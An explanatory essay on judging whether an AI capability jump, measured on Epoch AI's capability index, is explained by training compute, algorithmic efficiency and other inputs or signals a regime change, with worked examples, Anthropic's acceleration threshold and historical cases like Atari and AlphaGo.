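# Explaining an AI capability jump by its inputs before calling it a regime change

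## What it means for a model to be on trend for its inputs

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, with an agreed way to score the answers. When the best scores are plotted against the models' release dates, the points lie close to a straight line. This line is the calendar trend, and forecasters extend it to guess what next year's models will be able to do. Occasionally a model scores well above the line, and people argue about whether AI progress has entered a new regime, meaning a lasting change after which the old line will no longer predict how well new models score.

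A model's inputs are its training computation, data, algorithms, and the computation it uses when answering. Suppose a model gets the score that the trend line predicts for seven months later, but its developer trained it with five times as much computation as leading models of the day usually get. We may learn very little from that score, since larger training runs had already produced better models. If a run of that size normally gives a seven-month lead, the model is on trend for its inputs, even though it is ahead of the trend for its date. If a run of that size normally gives a two-month lead, the other five months still need an explanation. Telling these cases apart requires a scale for capability and a rule that connects the scale to the inputs.

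### A scale for capability

A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models of very different ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Models released a few years apart also often lack scores on the same benchmarks. A capability index gets around these problems by combining many benchmarks into one number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

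Its mathematics comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Give each model *m* a capability S, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(S_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from one table of results. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude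 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch doesn't use release dates or training compute to calculate ECI scores. So when the scores line up when plotted against time or the logarithm of compute, that pattern comes from the models, not from how the scores are calculated.

In Epoch AI's fit of September 2026, the frontier (the best score of any model released so far) follows a straight line that rises by 14 points a year from September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability had advanced by 6 points a year. Individual models scatter around the line. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April 2026, when the line was at 160.1, so it reached that score about six weeks early. This gap is unremarkable because Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a frontier model on that day ran from 157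 to 165.

A larger gap opened in the autumn, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Extending September's trend line to mid-November gives 168, which puts the model six points, or about five months, ahead. This lead is approximate because Epoch had changed the index's statistical method in the meantime, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The record score was still at the edge of September's 90% interval for that date, which also ended at 174.

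Epoch AI treats the ECI as a linear scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions fix the intervals on both scales. Ten points low on the scale therefore may not be the same gain in ability as ten points high up. This objection seems right to me, because the ECI formula guarantees equal steps only in the odds of benchmark success.

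[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The objection holds up against the formula, which guarantees equal steps only in the odds of benchmark success."]

Stretching in the upper part of the scale would look just like faster progress, so it matters most for claims of acceleration. It matters less when judging whether a model's score fits its inputs, provided the models being compared are close together on the scale.

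A single score also leaves out differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Whether a model is above the line can therefore depend on which benchmarks the index includes. It can also depend on how the index treats perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch reduces scores of 100% to 99.9% before fitting, and the strongest models have the most scores to reduce. A high index score also doesn't mean a model can work as well as an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none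 met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The time horizon is easier to picture. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below a stated level such as 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI's approach, found that its capability estimates accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling every four months or so.

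### Compute, algorithms and their product

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Developers increase compute by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Their training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year.

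Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less training compute, is much harder to measure. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates for different model families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a fixed starting method. A model with an effective compute of 10²⁷ performs as if its developer had trained it with the starting method and 10²⁷ operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combined annual growth of 4.5-fold in compute and threefold in efficiency to get more than tenfold growth in effective compute. It then multiplied this by another three for improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools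 or reason for longer, which gave more than thirtyfold a year. Multiplying Epoch's fivefold growth in compute by Ho and colleagues' sixfold growth in efficiency also gives thirtyfold, but Ho and colleagues' interval is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence for that figure.

### From inputs to a score

The rule that connects the two sides is short:

$$S = c + \beta \ln(C \cdot A)$$

S is the capability score, C is the training compute, A is the algorithmic efficiency, and c is a constant that depends on where the scale starts. β is the return to compute, and estimating it takes separate work. Because S is logarithmic in effective compute, each doubling of effective compute adds β ln 2 points, regardless of the size of the run.

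Ho and colleagues use the same rule in a slightly different form, with capability equal to *k* times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term *b* that is higher for better algorithms. The two formulas are identical when *k* = β and *b* = c + β ln A. They estimated *k* within families of models that share one recipe, so that compute varies while the algorithms stay fixed.

Models released on the same day can differ widely in capability when their training compute differs, as Meta's first LLaMA family shows. Meta released four sizes together in February 2023, and on Epoch's figures they score 96, 100, 107 and 110, rising with size and so with training compute. The gap between the smallest and the largest is almost 14 points, as much as the frontier now gains in a year.

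So where does the straight calendar line come from? Suppose C grows by a steady factor each year. Its logarithm then rises by a steady amount, g_C. Let the logarithm of A rise by g_A in the same way. After *t* years,

$$S(t) = \text{constant} + \beta\,(g_C + g_A)\,t$$

which is a straight line with slope β(g_C + g_A). Time appears in the formula only because compute and algorithms happen to grow with it. Time itself causes nothing. If every developer stopped buying chips and improving methods for a year, the calendar would advance and the scores would not.

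The slope can also change for more than one reason. It more than doubled in 2024 while compute kept growing at roughly its old rate, so the cause must lie in A, β or something the formula leaves out.

### Early by the calendar, on time for its inputs

Return to the model with five times the usual training compute, and let its algorithms be ordinary for the date. Its score exceeds the line by β ln 5. To convert that into time, divide by the slope. For a run *m* times the usual size,

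$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\ln m}{g_C + g_A}$$

and β has dropped out. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, g_C is 1.61 and g_A is 1.10, so the lead is 1.61/2.71, or 0.59 years. That is the seven months of the opening example. It may seem odd that a full year's growth in compute buys only seven months, but the calendar line carries a year of algorithmic progress as well, and the bigger run did not bring that along.

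The answer depends heavily on g_A. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold, the same run accounts for a lead of a little under six months. At the ends of their range, it accounts for twelve months or three and a half. Anyone who calls a seven-month lead fully explained, or a mystery, is therefore making an assumption about algorithmic progress, even if they don't intend to.

In the table's examples, the trend line is at 160 on the release date. Each year it rises 14 points, while compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold. "Usual" means the training compute typical of frontier models at that date.

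| Training compute | Score | Against the calendar trend | Against its inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × usual | 168 | 8 above | on trend |
| Usual | 168 | 8 above | 8 above |
| 5 × usual | 160 | on trend | 8 below |
| One fifth of usual | 160 | on trend | 8 above |
| One fifth of usual | 152 | 8 below | on trend |

A model that scores 160 here is on the calendar trend whether it took five times the usual compute or a fifth of it. In the first case the run was a disappointment, and in the second somebody has probably found a much better method. The calendar trend also pools companies whose inputs grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on compute as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's as growing threefold. That spending covers serving customers as well as training, but if training compute followed the same pattern, Anthropic's models would improve faster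 than OpenAI's even with identical algorithms and an identical β.

The rule treats C and A as separate, but they partly depend on each other because some algorithms help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network at a time. In this example, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. An unusually large run would then beat the rule's prediction without any new idea. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this effect, so they assume it does not occur.

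Steady growth is an assumption too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute grows about fivefold. The leading companies have outpaced the growth in world supply partly by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once that share is large. If growth in frontier training compute then slowed to 2.5-fold a year while efficiency kept growing threefold, the slope would fall from 14 points a year to about 10. New models would repeatedly score below the old calendar line even though each was on trend for its inputs.

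## Write down what would count as a regime change

Estimates of a model's inputs are uncertain enough to explain almost any score after the fact. The same large training run can account for all of a model's lead or only part of it, depending on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Someone who picks that rate after seeing the score can choose whether the lead looks explained.

It is safer to write down the possible explanations first, along with what each implies for results nobody has seen yet. Those results can favor one explanation over another only where their forecasts differ. A company whose researchers work much faster with AI might also train an unusually large model, so evidence of a large training run would not by itself rule out faster research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, took roughly this approach to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic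 model of April 2026 that started the current dispute. He set out four explanations and listed what to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big models also beat the ECI trend. Using five explanations separates the possibilities a little more finely.

### Five explanations and their forecasts

The score may be lucky or wrong. Todd points out that one model barely moves the best estimate of a trend. He adds that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up, in which case the company's own trend line would rise sharply while the industry's hardly moved. If the score was lucky, the next models will scatter around the old line, and the lead will shrink when someone repeats the test with other benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for acceleration on four measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. A fault in the index,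 by contrast, could raise the scores of every developer's strongest models at once. Agreement between indices gives only partial protection. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) suspects that scores may tend towards straight lines because benchmark makers react to new models and developers react to benchmarks.

Alternatively, an input may have risen above its usual trend just once. Todd describes an unusually large training run as bringing future capabilities into the present, at a rate of increase the developer can't sustain. In that case, the residual (the model's score minus the score its inputs predict) is near zero, and other developers' trends don't change. If the extra compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model should improve at most kinds of task.

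A lasting increase in how fast an input grows may also be a regime change. Suppose scores rise 14 points a year while compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold. If compute began to grow tenfold a year, the slope would rise to about 17.6 points. Each new model would score exactly as predicted from its inputs, yet the old calendar line would be almost four points too low after one year and about seven after two. The regime would have changed even though the inputs explain every score, because "explained by inputs" means only that the residual is small, not that the old line still forecasts new models.

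Faster growth can be temporary when it comes from an input that starts small, because that input can outgrow total spending only until it makes up a large part of that spending. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, applied this to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scored results. The essay estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of compute.

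Different inputs also affect different measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A jump that shows up in the capability index but not in the loss points to the later stages of training. In contrast, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found the loss falling about seven times faster after February 2026. A bigger pretraining run or a better pretraining method could directly cause that, but reinforcement learning could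 not.

A fourth possibility is that each unit of input now buys more capability. If the return to compute rises from β to β′ when effective compute stands at E₀, a later model with effective compute E has a residual of

$$(\beta'-\beta)\,\ln\frac{E}{E_0}$$

The residual therefore widens with every model. A single improvement in efficiency adds the same number of points to each later model and then no longer affects the slope. In Todd's version of a higher return, models are learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, so a model that can finish tasks lasting weeks can soon finish tasks lasting months. Progress would then speed up mainly on long, independent tasks. A reader replied under his essay that junior programmers who can finish a multiweek task aren't necessarily as good as senior ones at running a project for a year. That seems a fair objection to assuming that success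 on longer tasks will follow automatically, although people may be a poor guide to what models learn from training.

Higher returns can be hard to distinguish from a one-off jump. Some algorithms help more in larger runs, as in Davidson's invented example of mixture of experts, so the first very large run could show both effects. The next model of ordinary size would help separate them.

Finally, AI may be speeding up the research that improves AI, and this feedback can begin before AI can do all the research. METR (2026) criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. Under feedback, algorithmic efficiency grows faster than before. An outsider who assumed the old rate of improvement would therefore find a growing residual, while someone inside the company who measured efficiency directly would find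 one near zero. The gains would probably come first in skills such as programming, where researchers can check results quickly.

Feedback and faster input growth can also occur together. Faster researchers want to run more experiments, so their employer has a reason to buy more computing power for research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that counting this extra computing power cuts AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration below half. Anyone testing for feedback should decide beforehand whether to credit the progress from such purchases to AI or to the money spent.

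| Explanation | Next two or three models | Residual | Other developers | Kinds of task | Regime change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or measurement fault | Scatter around the old line | Shrinks on retesting | No change, unless they share a faulty index | A few benchmarks | No |
| One-off jump in an input | Rejoin the old line or run parallel to it | Near zero | No change | Most, if the input was pretraining compute | No |
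| Lasting faster growth of an input | Pull steadily further ahead | Near zero | Speed up if they can buy the same input | Those the input improves | Yes |
| Lasting rise in returns | Pull steadily further ahead | Widens | Speed up as they adopt the method | Those the method suits | Yes |
| Feedback | Pull further ahead, perhaps by more each time | Widens if efficiency is extrapolated, near zero if measured | Speed up if their own AI tools are good enough | First those with quick checks | Yes |

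Some past evidence is already available for the column on other developers. Epoch AI found that the ECI's slope changed in 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, that October. Both changes roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. But nostalgebraist observed in November 2026, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that the ECI speed-up of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company had doubled its pace once, as one would expect if Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

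Feedback should instead make the same company speed up again as its models improve. The data for single developers are sparse, and others attribute the late-2025 break to coding agents, so we can't choose between the two accounts from the dates alone. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, which is weak evidence against the idea that each company speeds up only once, since pretraining loss is a different measure from the ECI.

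### A jump, a parallel line and a bend

Suppose the calendar trend stands at 160 and rises 14 points a year, and a new model scores 166, which is six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a training run with about 3.2 times the usual compute would account for the whole lead. Suppose also that later frontier models arrive after 6, 12 and 18 months, when the original trend will have reached 167, 174 and 181.

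If compute returns to its old path, the later models score 167, 174 and 181. Progress will appear to stall, because the first successor beats the early model by only one point. To return to that path, the developer would have to train the successor with about 30% less compute than the early model, or wait almost nine months for the usual training run to grow as large as the early model's.

If compute returns to its old growth rate but not to its old level, every later run stays 3.2 times as large as it would have been. The models then score 173, 180 and 187, on a line parallel to the old trend and still five months ahead of it. This is still a one-off jump, because forecasters must raise their line once but can keep its slope.

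If the slope has doubled to 28 points a year starting with the early model, its successors will score 180, 194 and 208. The lead will grow from five months to 11, then 17, then 23.

It takes time to tell these lines apart because individual models scatter around the trend. In Epoch's September fit, the 90% interval reached about four points either side of the trend. A score of 170 after six months would fit both the old line and the parallel one. The gap between those two lines never grows, so distinguishing them takes the average of several models. The doubled slope is much easier to recognise because it is 14 points above the parallel line after a year.

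The early model's score of 166 isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a change in slope. It would have scored the same if the slope had doubled five months before its release, with no jump. The apparent speedup also depends on the length of the comparison. A six-point jump with no change in slope makes progress look 1.4 times as fast over a year that includes it, and 1.9 times as fast over six months.

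The real dispute has the same ambiguity. dprkay redrew a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tracks models on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of the index. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support a step with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. The choice of models can therefore decide the result, so it belongs in the plan along with the hypotheses.

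### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a definition of this kind. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons likely related to automated AI research.

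For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must observe or expect aggregate capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. The pace must also be double the fastest the company has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions, which prevents it from using an unusually slow period as the baseline. Automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, "as opposed to other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity". Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

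Of the five explanations, only feedback can meet these conditions. A lasting doubling that came entirely from buying more chips would break the calendar trend but not cross the threshold. However, the standard of proof for the cause is fairly low, since Anthropic asks only that it be plausible that automation played a substantial role.

A footnote defines the doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. If compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold. If compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. That is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year, so algorithmic progress must speed up by more than overall progress does.

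Researchers' labour must speed up by more than algorithmic progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If the supply of computing power doesn't accelerate, speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor then requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Her range of two to three times for algorithms becomes four to nine times for labour. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A reported doubling of researchers' productivity from AI would therefore fall well short of the threshold.

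Feedback can be strong even while the calendar trend stays straight, if AI speeds up research just as other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly to exclude this case, reasoning that a constant overall pace may be a good argument for expecting the trend to continue. The exclusion makes sense for a test of regime change, but an unbroken trend is still weak evidence that AI contributes little to research. The July wording also came three months after Mythos Preview, so it wasn't set in advance for that model, though it was for later ones. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

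A definition can also leave the cause open. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This threefold acceleration would count whether it came from chips or from algorithms. The median probability was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly and that improvements made after the main training run were the part most likely to speed up.

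## Collect the inputs, including those the developer does not publish

Leading developers publish few of their models' inputs, so outsiders have to estimate them from chips, prices, spending reports and occasional remarks by staff. With the growth rates used so far (fivefold a year for compute, threefold for efficiency), doubling a model's training compute gives about three months of progress, or 3.6 ECI points. A compute estimate that could be off by a factor of two in either direction therefore can't show whether a three-month lead needs further explanation.

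### Pretraining compute

One method counts the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training run actually achieves. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that each manage about 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 3×10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Outsiders can often find out how many chips a site holds, but they rarely know the run's length or utilisation. If it took between 60 and 120 days, at between 30% and 50% utilisation, the total is anywhere from 1.6×10²⁶ to 5.2×10²⁶. The chips also work about twice as fast with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit ones, so if the developer might have used eight-bit numbers, the top of the range rises to 10²⁷. The highest estimate is then more than six times the lowest, a gap equivalent to about eight months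 of progress.

The other method counts the work:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the token and four to correct the model. DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose parameters anyone can download, uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, so using the total would give an answer 18 times too high.

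For closed models, outsiders have to guess both N and D, and the errors multiply. Some try to infer N from the price. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists OpenAI's prices for that model as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those for GPT-4o. He thinks the prices probably reflect the model's size. They may, but the two ratios differ, and price also depends on profit margins, demand and the chips that run the model. Output speed is also an unreliable guide to size, since newer chips can make a large model fast. Neither price nor speed shows how many tokens the developer trained on. They can suggest that one model is much bigger than another from the same company, but not whether its training run was twice the usual size.

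Some statements from developers are much more useful than others. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than a single cluster could supply, and that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump. The need for several clusters is a concrete fact about the hardware, but the tenfold jump was a target, and it is unclear whether he meant raw or effective compute. A statement is most useful when it includes a quantity, specifies what the quantity covers and gives outsiders a way to check it. Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate such figures, since a huge run impresses investors and a small one makes the researchers look efficient.

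### Reinforcement learning and answering time

Reinforcement-learning compute is harder to estimate. The model generates attempts at each problem, and outsiders don't know how many it made or how long they were. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so each chip-hour yields fewer operations. A developer who says that half the "compute" went to reinforcement learning may mean half the chip-hours or half the operations.

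When developers don't publish their post-training compute, outsiders usually estimate it from its ratio to pretraining compute. Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. But by one estimate, once reasoning models arrived, developers could scale up the post-training behind them tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, so a ratio that was right in spring could be ten times too low by autumn. The first tenfold increase would add only 9% to total training compute, but the second would add about 80%.

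Compute at answering time is the input that outsiders can best control. They can set the time limit, the number of attempts and how long the model reasons, and count the billed tokens. They still don't know how many operations each token takes in a closed model, or whether the developer's system runs several attempts in parallel and returns the best. Developers tend to advertise scores from the highest setting. When such a score is compared with older models' ordinary scores, only the newer model has had the extra compute.

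### Data, algorithms and effort

Token counts measure the quantity of data but not its quality, for which there is no agreed unit. When a developer uses a larger model to write training data for a smaller one, training compute also becomes harder to count. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Suppose the large model took 10²⁷ operations and the small one 10²⁶. Including the larger run multiplies the small model's compute by 11, equivalent to more than ten months of progress. Either convention can work if the analyst also applies it to older models. But if the large model also serves customers and teaches several smaller ones, the analyst shouldn't add its full training compute to each of theirs.

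Algorithms are the input outsiders see least. Outsiders can read papers, study open models and listen to what former staff say, but for closed models they mostly infer algorithmic efficiency from performance. That is circular if the performance comes from the model under examination, because an efficiency estimate chosen to fit the model's score will always leave nothing unexplained. The estimate has to come from earlier models, or from experiments that measured the new method separately.

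Effort is easier to count, although the counts are crude. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In its GPT-5 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI based these totals on figures from *The Information*, a news site, and assumed that OpenAI spreads the cost of its research chips over two years. If OpenAI spreads the cost over four years, the 2024 total rises to $7 billion, and growth from 2024 to 2025 falls from 1.8-fold to 1.3-fold.

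More researchers and more experiments improve a model mainly by producing better algorithms, so an analyst who has already counted those algorithms shouldn't count the larger team as a separate cause of the same gain. Information about research effort is most useful when nobody has measured the algorithms, because a sudden increase in effort is a reason to expect faster algorithmic progress than usual.

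### GPT-5 did better with less

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, performed about as well as expected for its pretraining compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow based this expectation on eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta had released all eight within eight months, and tmychow assumed that Meta's methods improved little over so short a period. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its benchmark results matched or slightly beat the trend from the Llama models.

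GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each whole-numbered GPT had previously taken about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have required 10²⁷ operations for pretraining. OpenAI instead trained a smaller model with more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doesn't know the exact figures but thinks GPT-4.5 very likely took more training compute than GPT-5, counting the whole final run.

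Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. Even if the true reduction was only fivefold, someone who recorded pretraining compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model and found a large residual, while someone who recorded OpenAI's total research spending would have expected a stronger one. Final-run compute fell while reinforcement learning and research spending rose, so the size of the surprise depended on which inputs the prediction used.

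GPT-5 would also be a misleading baseline for judging its successor. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5's training run small because it was in a hurry and hadn't yet learned to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. If OpenAI then returned to its earlier trend in compute growth, the next run would be far larger than GPT-5's even though it was normal for the company over the longer term.

### Match the baseline to the trend

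A training run's size should be judged against the runs behind the trend line in question. If the line follows one company's models, those are the company's own earlier runs. If it follows the best-scoring models from any company, they are the runs that produced those models, which may not be the largest of the day. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat their best rivals.

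Suppose the industry's leading training runs use 5×10²⁶ operations, and that figure grows fivefold a year. A company that is behind has just used 2×10²⁶, and its runs have grown fourfold a year. One year later, the leading runs use 2.5×10²⁷ operations, while the company's own trend predicts 8×10²⁶. The company raises money and trains on 2.5×10²⁷, which is normal for the industry but 3.1 times what its own trend predicts. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, the extra compute should put the new model about five and a half months ahead of the company's trend. An analyst who compares the company's scores with the industry's compute will see an ordinary run and be unable to explain the lead.

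This matters for Anthropic because the dispute after Mythos Preview was about the company's own pace, and outsiders had to estimate that model's compute too. Estimating a company's compute over time takes several indirect steps. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, based on the power use of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of chip models. These estimates can be checked against OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which would rent between 600,000 and 900,000 H100s all year at $2 to $3 an hour. If OpenAI's fleet grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over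 the year. The two methods agree fairly well if OpenAI paid close to $2 an hour.

The evidence for Anthropic is thinner and less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill that year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, which would reconcile the two figures. The memo comes from a competitor, so it isn't neutral evidence, though OpenAI also has good reason to want an accurate estimate.

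Spending became harder to interpret in 2026. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, but some of the increase went to renting a data centre from xAI, possibly at a large premium. All these figures also cover a developer's total compute, so they track the growth of training runs only if the largest run's share stays about the same.

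Whether a 2017 forecast about Atari video games came true depends on whether the programs compared must have similar resources. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast the best median score that a program would reach across about 50 games by the end of that year. On the scale he used, random play scores 0% and a professional game tester scores 100%. The best result in 2016 was about 150%, and he extended the trend to predict 300–500%, with 80% confidence. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, marked the forecast correct because a system called Ape-X had reached 434%. But Ape-X used much more computing power and far more game experience than earlier programs. The best result he knew of with resources comparable to those of the 2016 papers was Rainbow's 223%, which is below the range he forecast.

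Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, said that comparing Ape-X with earlier systems mostly measured the resources available to AI researchers. At equal compute, he would have marked the forecast wrong. Only about a quarter of the rise from 150% to 434% came with comparable resources. That share may slightly understate what the newer methods contributed. Brundage thought Rainbow might have reached 300% with a longer run or a few additions, and Ape-X needed a new way of sharing work between machines to use its extra computing power. Still, progress had stayed on the calendar trend only because a developer used far more of the other inputs. If Ape-X had used ordinary resources and scored 223%, observers would have reported a slowdown.

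### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in all five of their formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal ones. No program had beaten a professional at the full-sized game before, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that people had thought this was at least a decade away. In a tournament against other Go programs, a version of AlphaGo running on one machine won 494 of 495 games.

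AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a position. It searched ahead through possible sequences of moves, combining the second network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games. This search used computing power during the game, so much of the hardware discussed in the later argument counts as compute at answering time.

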